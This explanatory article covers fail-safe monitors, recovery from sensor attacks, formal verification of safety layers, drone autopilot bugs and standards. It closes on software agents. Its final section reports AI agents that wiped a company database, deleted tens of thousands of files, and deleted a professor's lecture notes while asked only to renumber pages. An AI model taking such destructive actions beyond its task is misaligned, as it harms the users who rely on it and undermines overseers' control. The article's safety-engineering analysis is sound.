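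Al-Eryani simulated this cautious monitor and several others on the six-cell network, with an attacker who controlled two channels, one more than the budget.

| What the monitor does with conflicting data | Fallback takes over | Largest load deviation (overload above 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the state the attacker prefers | never | 52.9 |
| Finds the single state that fits all the data best | step 14 | 0.77 |
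| Switches as soon as the possible states conflict | step 5 | 0.23 |
| Switches when any possible state is outside the trigger set | step 13 | 0.58 |
| The same, but with out-of-date estimates | step 18 | 18.5 |

The cautious monitor left the primary controller in charge for eight steps longer than the one that switched at the first conflict, and still prevented an overload. The last row shows that a monitor acts too late if it ignores delay. It needs several successive measurements to work out the state, and the result describes the moment when the first of them was taken, so the monitor must project that state forward to the present.

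The best-fit monitor also prevented an overload here, but it is not guaranteed to do so. In the car example, the best fit to 60 m and 40 m is their average, 50 m, so the primary controller would stay in charge even if the obstacle were 40 m away.

Caution reduces availability, the share of time the system can do its normal work. When the obstacle is 60 m away, an attacker who controls one of the two sensors can report 40 m and make the car brake. Enough uncompromised sensors would prevent this, because the monitor could then determine the true distance.

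An attacker who can push the machine to the edge of the trigger set, for example through a compromised primary controller, can choose when the fallback runs even if all measurements are perfect. The fallback has to act at that edge, whatever brought the machine there, or the safety guarantee is lost. A designer can make each activation less disruptive or make the machine harder to push, but a better monitor would not help because the existing one already triggers the fallback correctly.

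### Attackers who falsify nothing

Sometimes an attacker changes the machine's surroundings and the sensors report the change accurately, as happened when protesters put cones on robotaxis. In a mobile network, someone with many phones can place real load on a cell. Cryptography can confirm which phone sent a report and that nobody altered it on the way, but these reports are genuine, so they pass these checks.

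Under this attack, the monitor still receives correct data and switches to the fallback in time, but the fallback may be too weak. In Al-Eryani's simulation, the network stayed within its limits when the attacker added up to 2 extra sessions per time step to one cell, but not when the attacker added 5, although the monitor switched correctly in both cases. The extra load had in effect shrunk the recoverable set, so a designer has to calculate that set for the greatest load an attacker could create, not only for ordinary traffic.

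### Random errors and the limits of the theorem

Random sensor errors are easier to handle than deliberate ones because they occur at a predictable rate. If 25 independent readings each have a typical error of 1 m, their average has a typical error of 20 cm, and an engineer can calculate how often the average will be off by more than a metre. Averaging does not cancel out an attacker's errors, and a thousand more readings from a corrupted sensor add no information.

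Most real systems face both. With noise, a range of nearby states fits even the honest readings. For noise of limited size, Al-Eryani shows that the possible values of the safety-relevant output differ by at most

D = 2v / γ,

where v is the greatest total noise in the readings that the monitor uses. The margin γ measures how strongly the remaining channels respond to a change in the output after the worst choice of 2q channels has gone. To avoid unnecessary activations, the monitor needs a gap of at least D between the region where the primary controller should be free to work and the point where the fallback takes over. In the six-cell network γ is 0.913 and the gap is 0.1. Noise of 0.03 gives a D of 0.066, which fits. Noise of 0.1 gives 0.22, which does not, and an attacker could then force the fallback while the network was well within its limits.

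The margin also matters because engineers seldom know a system's exact equations. When Al-Eryani estimated a network's equations from 400 samples, with an error of 0.14 percent, the yes-or-no test for sparse observability gave a budget of three corrupted channels, although the true budget was one. The small error had made some hidden differences visible in theory, but so faintly that any real noise would mask them. Requiring a minimum margin gave the correct budget.

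Imprecise equations also hinder the attacker, because the attack on two channels works perfectly only if the attacker knows the system exactly. With a 1 percent error in the attacker's model, the falsified data revealed the attack in 92 percent of trials, and with a 0.5 percent error in 76 percent.

The theorem assumes a linear system, in which doubling every cause doubles every effect, but real networks and vehicles are nonlinear. It also assumes that the attacker corrupts the same channels throughout. Most of the budgets come from one small ring, so their exact values would not carry over to another network. Al-Eryani's fast method for calculating the budget took about three minutes for a network of 500 cells, but the monitor still has to check every combination of channels that might be corrupted. With 20 channels and up to 5 corrupted, there are 15,504 combinations of five, probably too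 many to check at every step of a fast control loop.

### Recovering while the attack continues

Switching to the fallback achieves little if the fallback reads the same falsified sensors. Some recovery designs based on Simplex avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker has reached only the primary controller, according to *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The survey covers 30 papers and defines recovery as bringing a machine's physical state back to a target condition during an attack. "Shallow" recovery keeps the same controller and repairs its inputs, while "deep" recovery switches to a controller built for recovery. The survey found far more research on detecting attacks than on recovering from them.

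The first task is to estimate the state without the corrupted sensors. *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes a method that starts from a saved estimate and rolls it forward using the commands sent since. Suppose a car was 100 m from an obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s when its monitor last had a trustworthy estimate, and it has since been commanded to brake at 3 m/s² for two seconds. It should have covered 34 m, which puts it 66 m from the obstacle and travelling at 14 m/s. If the brakes delivered only 2.5 m/s², the estimated distance is wrong by 1 m after two seconds and by 4 m after four. Because this error keeps growing, the method is suitable only for short manoeuvres.

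The saved estimate must also predate the attack. This is difficult to ensure when an attacker shifts the readings by a centimetre a second, because several minutes of estimates may be wrong before anyone detects the attack.

The second task is to steer the machine to a safe target. Lu and colleagues describe a common formulation, in which a computer selects the sequence of commands with the lowest cost, such as the least effort, subject to three requirements:

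- Each state follows from the one before according to x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where x is the state, u is the command, and A and B describe how the machine responds.
- Every state along the way is in the safe set.
- The last state is in the target set, such as standing still on the hard shoulder.

The recovery route matters as well as the target. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) adds the requirement that a recovery path not expose the system to further attacks. For example, a drone whose satellite signal is under attack should not fly home past the attacker's transmitter.

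### Recovery experiments

*Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which false satellite signals make a drone appear higher than it is. Without a defence, the drone descends and eventually lands. The paper's algorithm detects that the reported altitude does not fit the commands the drone has carried out. It then replaces the reading with a prediction from a physical model and returns the drone to a safe height. The algorithm recovered more often than two earlier methods, and did slightly better when it could identify the falsified sensor and keep using the others.

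Karthik Pattabiraman of the University of British Columbia presented two other methods, according to the meeting summary *Session 4* (2022). The first, PID-Piper, is designed for attacks that make ordinary feedback controllers overreact to false readings by trying to correct an error that does not exist. It switches to a second, machine-learned controller for as long as the attack lasts. The fallback is therefore the learned component, the reverse of the usual Simplex arrangement, and needs verifying. The second, DeLorean, identifies the corrupted sensors, cuts them off from the controller and replays states from before the attack. It can handle attacks on several sensors at once.

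SHIELD, a system from Florida International University, looks for signs of an attack in a drone's power use and processor activity. According to FIU News' *Shield activated researchers build a defense to protect drones from cyberattacks*, it identifies the type of attack and then starts a recovery procedure designed for that type. *Shields Up* reports that in laboratory tests detection took 0.21 seconds on average and recovery 0.36 seconds. Even if the recovery time doesn't include detection, a drone flying at 15 m/s would travel less than 9 m in the combined time. However, this approach works only for types of attack that the designers foresaw. A false satellite signal may also leave little trace in the power use if the receiver processes it like any other signal.

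A safety filter can work without identifying the attack. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) describes one that works like the cautious monitor. For every combination of sensors that might be free of attack, it calculates where the drone could be. It then changes the primary controller's command as little as possible to make it safe in all of those positions. The team tested the filter on a real drone that had to stay inside a 6 m by 6 m square, and falsified one position reading in four ways. In one attack, the reading was a quarter of the true value, so a drone 2.8 m from the centre appeared to be only 0.7 m away and kept going.

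An ordinary safety filter let the drone leave the square in three of the four attacks. The new filter brought it back each time and kept it inside. The test was easier than a real attack would be, because the researchers copied the first set of measurements in software to make the second, then falsified one copy. The two sets therefore differed only because of the attack, while two real sets of sensors would also differ through ordinary error.

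Sometimes no command is safe for every position the drone might be in, and the filter then orders the drone to stop and hover. The flight controller carried out this order using its own sensor data, which the attack did not affect. If an attacker had falsified that data too, the drone might have drifted while appearing to stand still.

### Choosing a safe place during the emergency

All these methods require a known safe area. In *Request for Information on the National Cyber-Physical Systems Resilience Plan*, a response to a US government consultation, Cardenas (2024) objects that existing recovery algorithms steer towards safe areas calculated in advance. They fail if nobody loaded a safe area for the place where the attack happens, or if the area is not safe at the time. For example, a car park that is empty and safe to land in at dawn may be full of people by noon. Cardenas, who also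 worked on the altitude experiment, proposes that an AI model choose the landing site from the drone's camera images while a conventional controller flies the drone there.

*Drones that Think on their Feet* (Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in a detailed simulated city. Software first finds flat surfaces in the camera image and sends up to five of them to a vision-language model, which ranks them by safety. The drone flies to a point above the top-ranked one, and the model checks the site again from there. If the model rejects it, the process starts again.

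In 20 runs, each from a different place in the city, the drone used GPT-5, a 2025 model that had made no mistakes in simpler tests. It landed safely on an open rooftop in 15 runs. It landed on roofs crowded with air-conditioning equipment in two others and on a highway in two more. In the remaining run, the model rejected one site after another, and in the tenth round it mistook pipes on a clear roof for birds. The drone then reached its limit and made a forced landing. With only 20 runs, the true success rate could be between about 51 and 91 percent.

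One highway landing shows how hard it is to judge a site that changes. The model repeatedly selected an empty stretch of road, and twice a vehicle arrived before the drone did. The second check caught this both times, but in the fifth round the road was clear and the drone landed. The model's output had included the risk of oncoming traffic from the start, but its instructions required it to always pick the least risky surface in view and never refuse.

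Speed is another difficulty. GPT-5 took an average of 26 seconds to answer, and a safe landing typically needed 2.2 rounds of two questions each, so the drone would wait nearly two minutes, not counting flight time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fastest model tested, would have needed about 17 seconds, and it chose safe sites in at least 80 percent of runs in the simpler tests. Newer models may be faster and better. But the strongest models run in data centres, so an attacker who jams the drone's radio link also cuts it off from the model guiding its landing. A model small enough to run on the drone avoids this, but GPT-5-nano, which stood in for such models, chose the clear roof over the cluttered one in only 20 percent of trials in one of the two test scenes.

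Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues accept that a language model may propose a target that is unsafe or that the drone cannot reach, so they plan to have a verifier check each proposal, much as the monitor does in the Black-Box Simplex design. A verifier could calculate whether the battery will last and use lidar to confirm that a roof is flat, but it would be much harder to verify that no car will come round the bend.

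The city experiment also assumed that the camera, lidar and motors stayed trustworthy throughout the landing. That is reasonable if the attacker falsifies only the satellite signal. An attacker who can also deceive the camera, perhaps with markings painted on a roof, might be able to choose where the drone lands.

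## Verifying the safety layer itself

The argument for fail-safe layers moves the burden of proof from the primary controller to the monitor, the switch and the fallback. For these parts, engineers have to show that:

- the fallback keeps the machine safe from every state in the recoverable set
- the monitor detects its conditions
- the switch hands over control before its deadline
- the software matches the design
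- the parts still work when they run together.

No single method covers the whole list, and each rests on assumptions that engineers have to check in some other way.

### Reachability analysis of the fallback

Reachability analysis computes all the states a machine could reach under its fallback from a given set of starting states. If none of them is unsafe and the computation stops finding new ones, the fallback is safe from that starting set for as long as it runs. The safety guarantee has no basis without this verification, yet Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) point out in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that many papers on Simplex simply assume a verified fallback.

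No general procedure can compute the exact set of reachable states for machines that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. Tools therefore compute a larger set that is certain to contain them all. If the larger set contains no unsafe state, the fallback is safe. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the approximation may have added a state the machine can't reach.

The car that brakes from 20 m/s at 6 m/s² needs 33.3 m to stop. A crude tool might divide the braking into one-second steps and use the speed at the start of each step for the whole step. It would then give a stopping distance of 42.7 m, and a monitor based on it would trigger the fallback more than 9 m too early. Steps of a tenth of a second reduce the figure to 34.3 m but take ten times as much computation.

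Maderbacher and colleagues start with a small region of states proven safe and enlarge it while the machine runs. When the primary controller proposes a command that would leave the region, the fallback takes over. A program then analyses what the fallback would have done from the state that the command would have produced. If the program can prove that state safe, it adds the state to the region, and the monitor won't interfere there again. If it can't, it searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that would return the machine to the region. Their case studies include an autonomous car on a race track. The method reduces unnecessary activations of the fallback, but it changes the switching rule after engineers have approved it, so they have to verify the program that makes the changes.

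All such proofs concern a model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that they become invalid when the real machine deviates significantly from it. If a wet road reduces the car's braking to 5 m/s², it needs 40 m to stop, and the proof for 33.3 m no longer applies. The designer can include weaker braking in the model, but this makes the recoverable set smaller.

### Theorem proving and aircraft collision avoidance

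A theorem prover checks a logical argument instead of computing sets of states. KeYmaera X is a prover for machines that combine software decisions with physical motion. Its safety theorems typically have the form

start → [(control; motion)*] safe,

which means that a machine that starts in an allowed state is still safe after any number of rounds of control and motion. "Control" here stands for an envelope, the full range of commands that the proof permits, so the theorem covers every controller that stays within it.

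Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, explain how a companion method, ModelPlex, turns such an envelope into a monitor. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives a simple example. A controller sets a car's velocity v at least once every T seconds, and the car's position p must stay above zero. The essential part of the monitor's formula is

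p + Tv > 0.

If the car is 10 m from the limit and T is half a second, the monitor accepts any approach slower than 20 m/s. ModelPlex derives the formula from the verified envelope, so engineers don't have to translate the proof into a switching rule by hand and risk getting it wrong.

The best-known application is ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners. ACAS X looks up its instructions to pilots in two tables produced by optimisation, the larger of which has about 38 million entries. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out a safe region for each instruction, meaning the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the instruction will not come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other aircraft. They proved the regions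 correct in KeYmaera, the prover's predecessor, and compared them with the table. This identified entries that were provably safe and others that could lead to a near collision, which they reported to the developers.

Each safe region was written as two formulas. One refers to every future moment of the encounter, which makes the proof simpler. The other directly describes the region's boundary, which a computer can check quickly. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) notes that the first formula is too slow to check in a real aircraft. The evidence therefore includes a proof that the two are equivalent.

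The proof assumes that the aircraft's measurements are perfect, that neither aircraft turns, and that the other one neither changes speed nor starts to climb or descend. It also assumes that the pilot responds within five seconds and then accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity or more. These assumptions strongly affect the size of the region. Suppose both aircraft are level at the same height and the system orders a climb of 1,500 feet a minute. If the aircraft stays level during the five-second delay, it is 100 feet higher after about 10.6 seconds. But the model also covers a pilot who does the wrong thing during the delay. If the pilot accelerates downwards at a third of gravity for those five seconds, the aircraft needs about 30 seconds to get 100 feet above the other one.

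Later work has relaxed some of these limits. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the other pilot decides independently and may manoeuvre. Another obstacle was the human work required for the original proof, which took hundreds of hours according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022). The method in that paper generates the boundary formula automatically.

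Teuber and colleagues used the same safe regions to examine neural networks that replace the table. Each network had six hidden layers of 45 neurons, and they examined a separate case for each of eight previous instructions. With the other aircraft in level flight, they proved the new instructions safe when the previous one was "do not climb" or "do not descend". In each of the other six cases, they found between about 5,000 and 49,000 regions of unsafe advice. In one example, the network's instruction changes from climb to descend, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. A less complete search that let the other aircraft climb or descend found failures in the two safe cases as well. Engineers can still use an exhaustive list of unsafe regions to identify where a fallback must take over.

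### From the proof to the running code

A correct switching rule does not help if the program implementing it has a mistake. NASA engineers write monitors in Copilot, a small language whose compiler translates them into C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the translation is correct.

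The tool first shows that the Copilot monitor and the C program start in matching states. It then shows that if their states match at one step and they receive the same input, they raise the same alarms and their states match at the next step. The two therefore behave identically for as long as they run. In tests, the tool found several bugs in Copilot. One was in a function that returns the sign of a number. For an input of zero, the C version returned 1 instead of 0. A monitor that used the sign of the closing speed could have treated an object at a constant distance as approaching.

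The team used the tool on monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The proof still relies on the C compiler, on a mathematical model of the compiler's output, and on the code that responds to an alarm. The team checked the monitors' running time and memory use with random tests rather than a proof. This is weaker evidence for a switch with a hard deadline, because the longest delay seen in testing may not be the longest possible.

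The proof also cannot show that the engineers chose the right condition to monitor. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether engineers built the system correctly, from validation, which checks whether they built the right system. A perfect translation of a badly chosen condition passes verification but fails validation.

### Contracts and assurance cases

Engineers can check how the parts fit together by giving each one a contract, which states what the part assumes and what it guarantees in return. Cofer and his team used a tool called AGREE to verify such contracts for their taxiing aircraft. Contracts for the braking car could look like this:

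| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | working hardware, permitted weather | distance within 1 m, speed within 0.5 m/s, readings at most 0.1 s old |
| Monitor | the sensors' guarantee | a check every 0.1 s, and an alarm at 55.8 m when the measured speed is 20 m/s |
| Switch | an alarm from the monitor | braking within 0.5 s |
| Fallback | enough distance for the current speed | a stop before the obstacle |

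The tool checks whether the guarantees together support every assumption. If a new supplier's brakes take 0.6 seconds to respond, the check fails, because the monitor would have to act at 58.7 m. The engineers can then change the monitor's contract without repeating the analysis of the fallback. This check does not prove that each part meets its contract, so someone still has to test the brakes.

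An assurance case collects the evidence in one structured argument. It starts with a main claim, such as "the aircraft stays on the pavement", and divides it into smaller claims until each one is supported by a proof, a test or an analysis. Cofer's team built theirs with Resolute, a tool that ties the argument to a model of the system's architecture. Its supporting claims were that the monitors were diverse, that the component choosing between them was correct, and that the system avoided unnecessary stops. To support the correctness claim, they generated the component, along with a proof, from a formal specification.

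Writing the claims can be the hardest part of verification. In one case study in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), the developers had not formalised detailed requirements, so the researchers first had to find out what the system was supposed to do. No proof will test an assumption that nobody has written into a contract.

### Bugs in drone fail-safes

The open-source autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot contain many such unwritten assumptions. Their fail-safes have no learned parts, but testers have still found serious bugs in them.

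*Avis* (Taylor, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied 215 reported bugs in the two programs. Mishandled sensor failures made up 20 percent of all the bugs but 40 percent of those that caused a crash. The researchers then looked for more bugs by fault injection, deliberately making parts fail in a simulator. Even a simple drone with seven sensors has more than 100,000 possible combinations of failed sensors and failure times every second, so they concentrated on the moments when the autopilot changes mode. They found ten previously unknown bugs, two of which the developers had confirmed by publication.

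One crash began when the inertial sensors failed during a landing, less than 2 m above the ground. ArduPilot detected the failure correctly and started to fly home by GPS. This is safe at normal heights, but GPS measures altitude too imprecisely for this near the ground, and the drone crashed. Finishing the landing would have been safe. The developers had in effect assumed that the recoverable set for flying home extended down to the ground.

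Fuzzing is a related method that runs a system many times with automatically varied events. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues applied it to a search-and-rescue drone system built on PX4 in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026). They simulated 11,160 flights, varying when a pilot or a fail-safe changed the flight mode, and 77 flights failed. The failures fell into eleven kinds, of which eight were real faults and three were mistakes in the rules for judging the tests. The system's developers had found only one of the eight faults in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights.

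Ordinary testing can miss such faults because they depend on timing. When a pilot tried to take control in the first second of take-off, the drone ignored the command in all 20 runs. Between one and five seconds, it ignored the command in 65 percent of runs. After five seconds, it ignored the command in none, so a tester who always waited until the drone was in the air would never have seen the problem.

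The researchers tried to reproduce six of the faults on a real drone and succeeded with four. In one, the drone switched rapidly between landing and continuing its mission, and the test pilot had to intervene to prevent a crash. The other two faults involved a geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross. The simulator apparently modelled the geofence badly, so passing a test in it would also be weak evidence that the geofence works.

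In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents read the code of PX4 and ArduPilot, suggest possible flaws and write simulator tests for them. After human experts checked the results, 105 previously unknown flaws remained. The researchers class only eight as failures to enforce a safeguard, but other kinds of flaws can also disable a safeguard. In one case, a pause command changed the displayed mode to "hold" while the drone kept flying towards its next waypoint.

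Two of the flaws in PX4 show how a fallback can work as designed and still be unsafe. An operator can move a drone's home position during flight, but PX4 does not reliably check whether the new position is inside a no-fly zone. If it is, and the drone later loses its radio link, the fail-safe flies the drone home into the zone. The other flaw affects drones in a narrow corridor between two no-fly zones. A drone that drifts into one zone backs out into the other, then reverses again, possibly until a person takes over. The escape rule is reasonable for a single zone, and a proof about a single zone would not have revealed the problem.

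These numbers do not show how many bugs remain. The researchers set aside 235 of the 428 flaws the agents proposed because testing those would have required hardware such as cameras or grippers. Fuzzing can show that a fail-safe is wrong, but a clean result supports a claim about its reliability only if there are enough tests and they resemble real use.

### How much testing is enough

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians look for the λ that makes this chance 5 percent:

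λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a system runs for n hours without a failure, engineers can conclude with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. To demonstrate a rate below one failure per billion hours, they need about 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand vehicles running nonstop accumulate 8.76 million hours a year, so they would need about 342 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

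Software updates make this worse, because a new version may contain new faults. If the fleet gets an update every three months and the count of operating hours restarts each time, it never collects more than 2.2 million hours on one version. That supports a claim of one failure in about 730,000 hours.

The number of tests required also depends on the formula. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes using Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages, to calculate how many tests would certify a failure probability of one in a billion with 99 percent confidence. Applied directly, it requires about 2.3 billion billion tests, which would take 73 years at a billion tests a second. The formula for a record without failures requires only 4.6 billion because it accounts for how rare failures are, but even that is impractical for flights or drives.

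A fail-safe layer can make the task manageable by dividing it in two. Suppose the primary controller creates an emergency at most once in a million hours, and the layer fails in at most one emergency in 1,000. The system then has at most one accident in a billion hours. The fleet of 1,000 vehicles can demonstrate the first figure in about four months, and 3,000 staged emergencies without a failure can demonstrate the second. But the staged emergencies must resemble the real ones. If testers stage them in clear weather and the real ones occur mostly in fog, the tests don't establish the second figure.

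### Failures with a shared cause

The same multiplication makes a second safety layer look attractive. If two independent layers each fail once in 1,000 demands, both fail together once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that disables both. The chance of a joint failure is then

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001,

or about once in 10,000 demands. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause, so a third layer with the same weakness would hardly improve the result.

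Testing cannot easily show that shared causes are rare. For the pair of layers to come close to one failure in a million demands, at most about one in 1,000 of a layer's failures can have a shared cause. To demonstrate that with 95 percent confidence, engineers would have to observe 3,000 failures of one layer without finding a shared cause. At one failure per 1,000 demands, this would take 3 million demands, as many as they would need to test the pair directly. Engineers therefore have to argue for independence mainly from the design.

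Using different sensors and programs helps, but links between them can undo the benefit. In the taxiing aircraft, the vision monitor reset the GPS position, and either vision or GPS could supply the inertial monitor's starting value. A wrong vision estimate could therefore have spread to all three. Engineers can look for such links by tracing every input, power supply, clock and software library that two layers share.

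### Where the proofs run out

Perception is the weakest point for verification because a proof needs a precise statement of what a component should do. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, notes that properties referring to things in the world, such as "every pedestrian", often have no mathematical form. It adds that monitors lack ground truth, since a car that already had the pedestrians' true positions would not need a detector.

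A monitor generated from a proof still has this weakness if a neural network supplies its inputs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* also notes that a monitor cannot observe every property that engineers can prove. For example, a car cannot directly measure how hard it could brake on the ice ahead.

One reply is to specify perception indirectly. The National Academies committee suggests training a generative model to imitate changes such as bad weather, and verifying the detector against the images that model can produce. The proof covers only the changes the model imitates, and existing verification methods are far from handling large vision networks. The committee also notes that a system can often check its predictions shortly afterwards. A few seconds after a car predicts a pedestrian's path, for example, it can observe where the pedestrian went.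 That is too late to prevent an accident but early enough to detect that perception is getting worse, so the car can slow down or stop operating.

A learned fallback or monitor brings back the problem the safety layer was meant to solve. Its average performance is a poor guide to its safety. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in gusty wind. It did very well in tests, but their analysis proved it unsafe in large parts of its range, because unlikely gusts could make it fail. A fallback operates mostly in unlikely situations, so this weakness matters more for it than for a primary controller.

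Some learned components can be formally verified. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 artificial neurons, enough for a collision-avoidance network that receives a few numbers but far too few for one that interprets camera images. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a way to check learned certificates while the machine runs, instead of proving everything in advance. These certificates are neural networks that mark out a region where a controller should be safe. A monitor checks the certificate only for the states the machine could reach next, and it can trigger the fallback if the check fails. The method worked in a simulated satellite rendezvous, but it needs a correct model of the satellite's motion and a fallback that works from the current state.

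A chain of monitors, each checking the one before, can end if each is simpler than the thing it checks, because at some point a monitor is small enough to verify completely. A watchdog timer, for instance, is little more than a counter. The monitor it checks has to reset it every tenth of a second, and if the reset does not come, the timer triggers the fallback. This catches a monitor that has crashed or frozen, but not one that keeps running and wrongly judges the situation safe, which is the more likely failure of a learned monitor.

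Adding more layers also introduces risk. Chambers and colleagues describe a drone with one fail-safe that acts after 20 seconds without a radio signal and another, deeper in the autopilot, that acts after 60 seconds. This gives the drone a chance to recover before the cruder response begins, but the two layers can issue conflicting commands. The rapid switching that nearly crashed the test drone was such a conflict, between the mission software and the autopilot's landing mode.

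### What standards ask for

ASTM F3269 is the standard that deals most directly with run-time assurance. Its 2017 version describes how to keep a drone's flight within safe bounds when the drone contains "complex functions", a term that Cofer applies to learned components. According to Cofer, it was meant to persuade the US Federal Aviation Administration that a monitored system needs no new certification each time developers change the complex function. The 2021 revision extended the practice to aircraft in general.

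DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, also affects the safety layer. It requires evidence that a program does what its requirements specify and nothing else. Cofer explains that nobody can trace the numbers inside a neural network back to requirements, so the architecture around the network has to prevent unexpected behavior. A supplement, DO-333, gives guidance on using mathematical proofs as evidence, which could include proofs like those of Scott and colleagues.

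The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concentrates on the learned component. According to *GURU*, aviation guidance, including EASA's 2024 and 2026 documents, puts such components through a development process with independent verification. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are preparing a similar joint process standard. A fail-safe layer can support this process but does not replace it. Hobbs and colleagues likewise warn that the primary controller must itself deserve some confidence.

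For cars, this work falls under several standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera misinterpreting a shadow. UL 4600 calls for developers of autonomous vehicles to produce a safety case, a form of assurance case.

These standards do not fully cover trigger attacks. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 leave deliberate attacks to cybersecurity standards such as ISO/SAE 21434, which covers attacks on a vehicle's electronic systems. That includes forged radio messages but not a traffic cone placed on the bonnet of a robotaxi, because no component has failed, nobody has broken into the software, and the sensors have correctly detected an object. None of these standards limits how often or how cheaply an outsider can force a vehicle to stop.

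Developers can add such a requirement themselves. The assurance case for the taxiing aircraft already included a claim about unnecessary stops, although that claim covered ordinary errors, not attacks. A robotaxi company could claim that one person without special equipment cannot keep a car stopped for more than five minutes, and pay testers to try to disprove it.

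## Fail-safes for software agents

A software agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing files, changing a database or paying for an order, and carries them out by calling other programs, known as tools. The model is an unverified primary controller. The agent is easy to stop because it has no physical momentum, but stopping it does not undo the actions it has already taken.

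Agents can cause damage very quickly. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, Mallett (2026) reports that a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes another agent that allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, a user who took half a minute to notice and press stop would lose about 14,000 files. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The count can't be converted into an accident rate because nobody knows how many agents were running.

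### What an agent leaves behind when it stops

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then sends a confirmation email. If a monitor halts the agent after it books the flight, the traveller has paid for the flight but has no hotel or car. Somebody still has to finish the booking or cancel the flight before the refund period ends.

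For a task with several actions, a safe state is one in which either all the actions have taken effect or none have. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) bases its definition of a transaction on this idea. The transaction commits, making its effects final, only if it meets the task's conditions. Otherwise the system reverses the effects or compensates for them.

Restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's working state, is not enough for safe recovery. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a system can always roll back the agent's context but can only partly roll back the outside world. If an agent books a flight and is then restored to a checkpoint from before the booking, it has no record of the flight, but the airline does. If the agent then starts again, it may buy a second ticket.

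Some effects can be fully undone, for example by replacing an edited file with a saved copy. Others can only be offset by a new action, called a compensating action. A refund compensates for a payment, and cancelling a hotel room compensates for booking it, although the hotel may keep a fee. Compensation comes from a 1987 database design called Saga, which *POLAR* (2026) traces to recent agent systems. In this design, each step of a long task has a compensating step, and after a failure the system runs these in reverse order. Neither method works for a confirmation email, because a correction does not make the recipient forget the first message.

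*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a state exactly: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible can write it back without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An accident on 4 November 2026 happened to meet all three. William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of his lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the files survived only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where the agent could not reach them.

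Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 tools for agents into five classes of reversibility. The lowest class, for tools that change nothing, contains 333 tools. Of the other 203, 115 are in the highest class, which includes anything that delivers content to outsiders. The ratings are drafts, and when one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI model, 75 stayed the same, 67 moved to a higher class and 6 moved to a lower one. The sample deliberately over-represented the middle classes, so it does not give an error rate for the whole list, but it suggests that people often overestimate how reversible an action is.

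### A database migration stopped midway

A migration changes the structure of a database, often while people are using it. Suppose an online shop keeps the full names of a million customers in one column, and an agent has to split them into given names and surnames. In a careless plan, the agent moves each surname out of the old column into a new one. If a fail-safe monitor halts the agent after 400,000 customers, the halt breaks the shop, because its old software can't find surnames for those 400,000 and its new software can't find them for the other 600,000.

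A better plan is to add two empty columns, copy the names into them, switch the shop's software to the new columns, and only then delete the old one.

| Where the agent halts | Condition of the shop | How to go back |
|---|---|---|
| While copying names | Works as before, using the old column | Delete the new columns |
| After switching the software | Works, using the new columns | Copy recent changes into the old column, then switch back |
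| After deleting the old column | Works if the copies were correct | Recover the old column from a backup |

The agent can halt safely at any of these points because the shop can keep running. Only the last step destroys information, and the agent should not take it until a separate program has compared the new columns with the old one.

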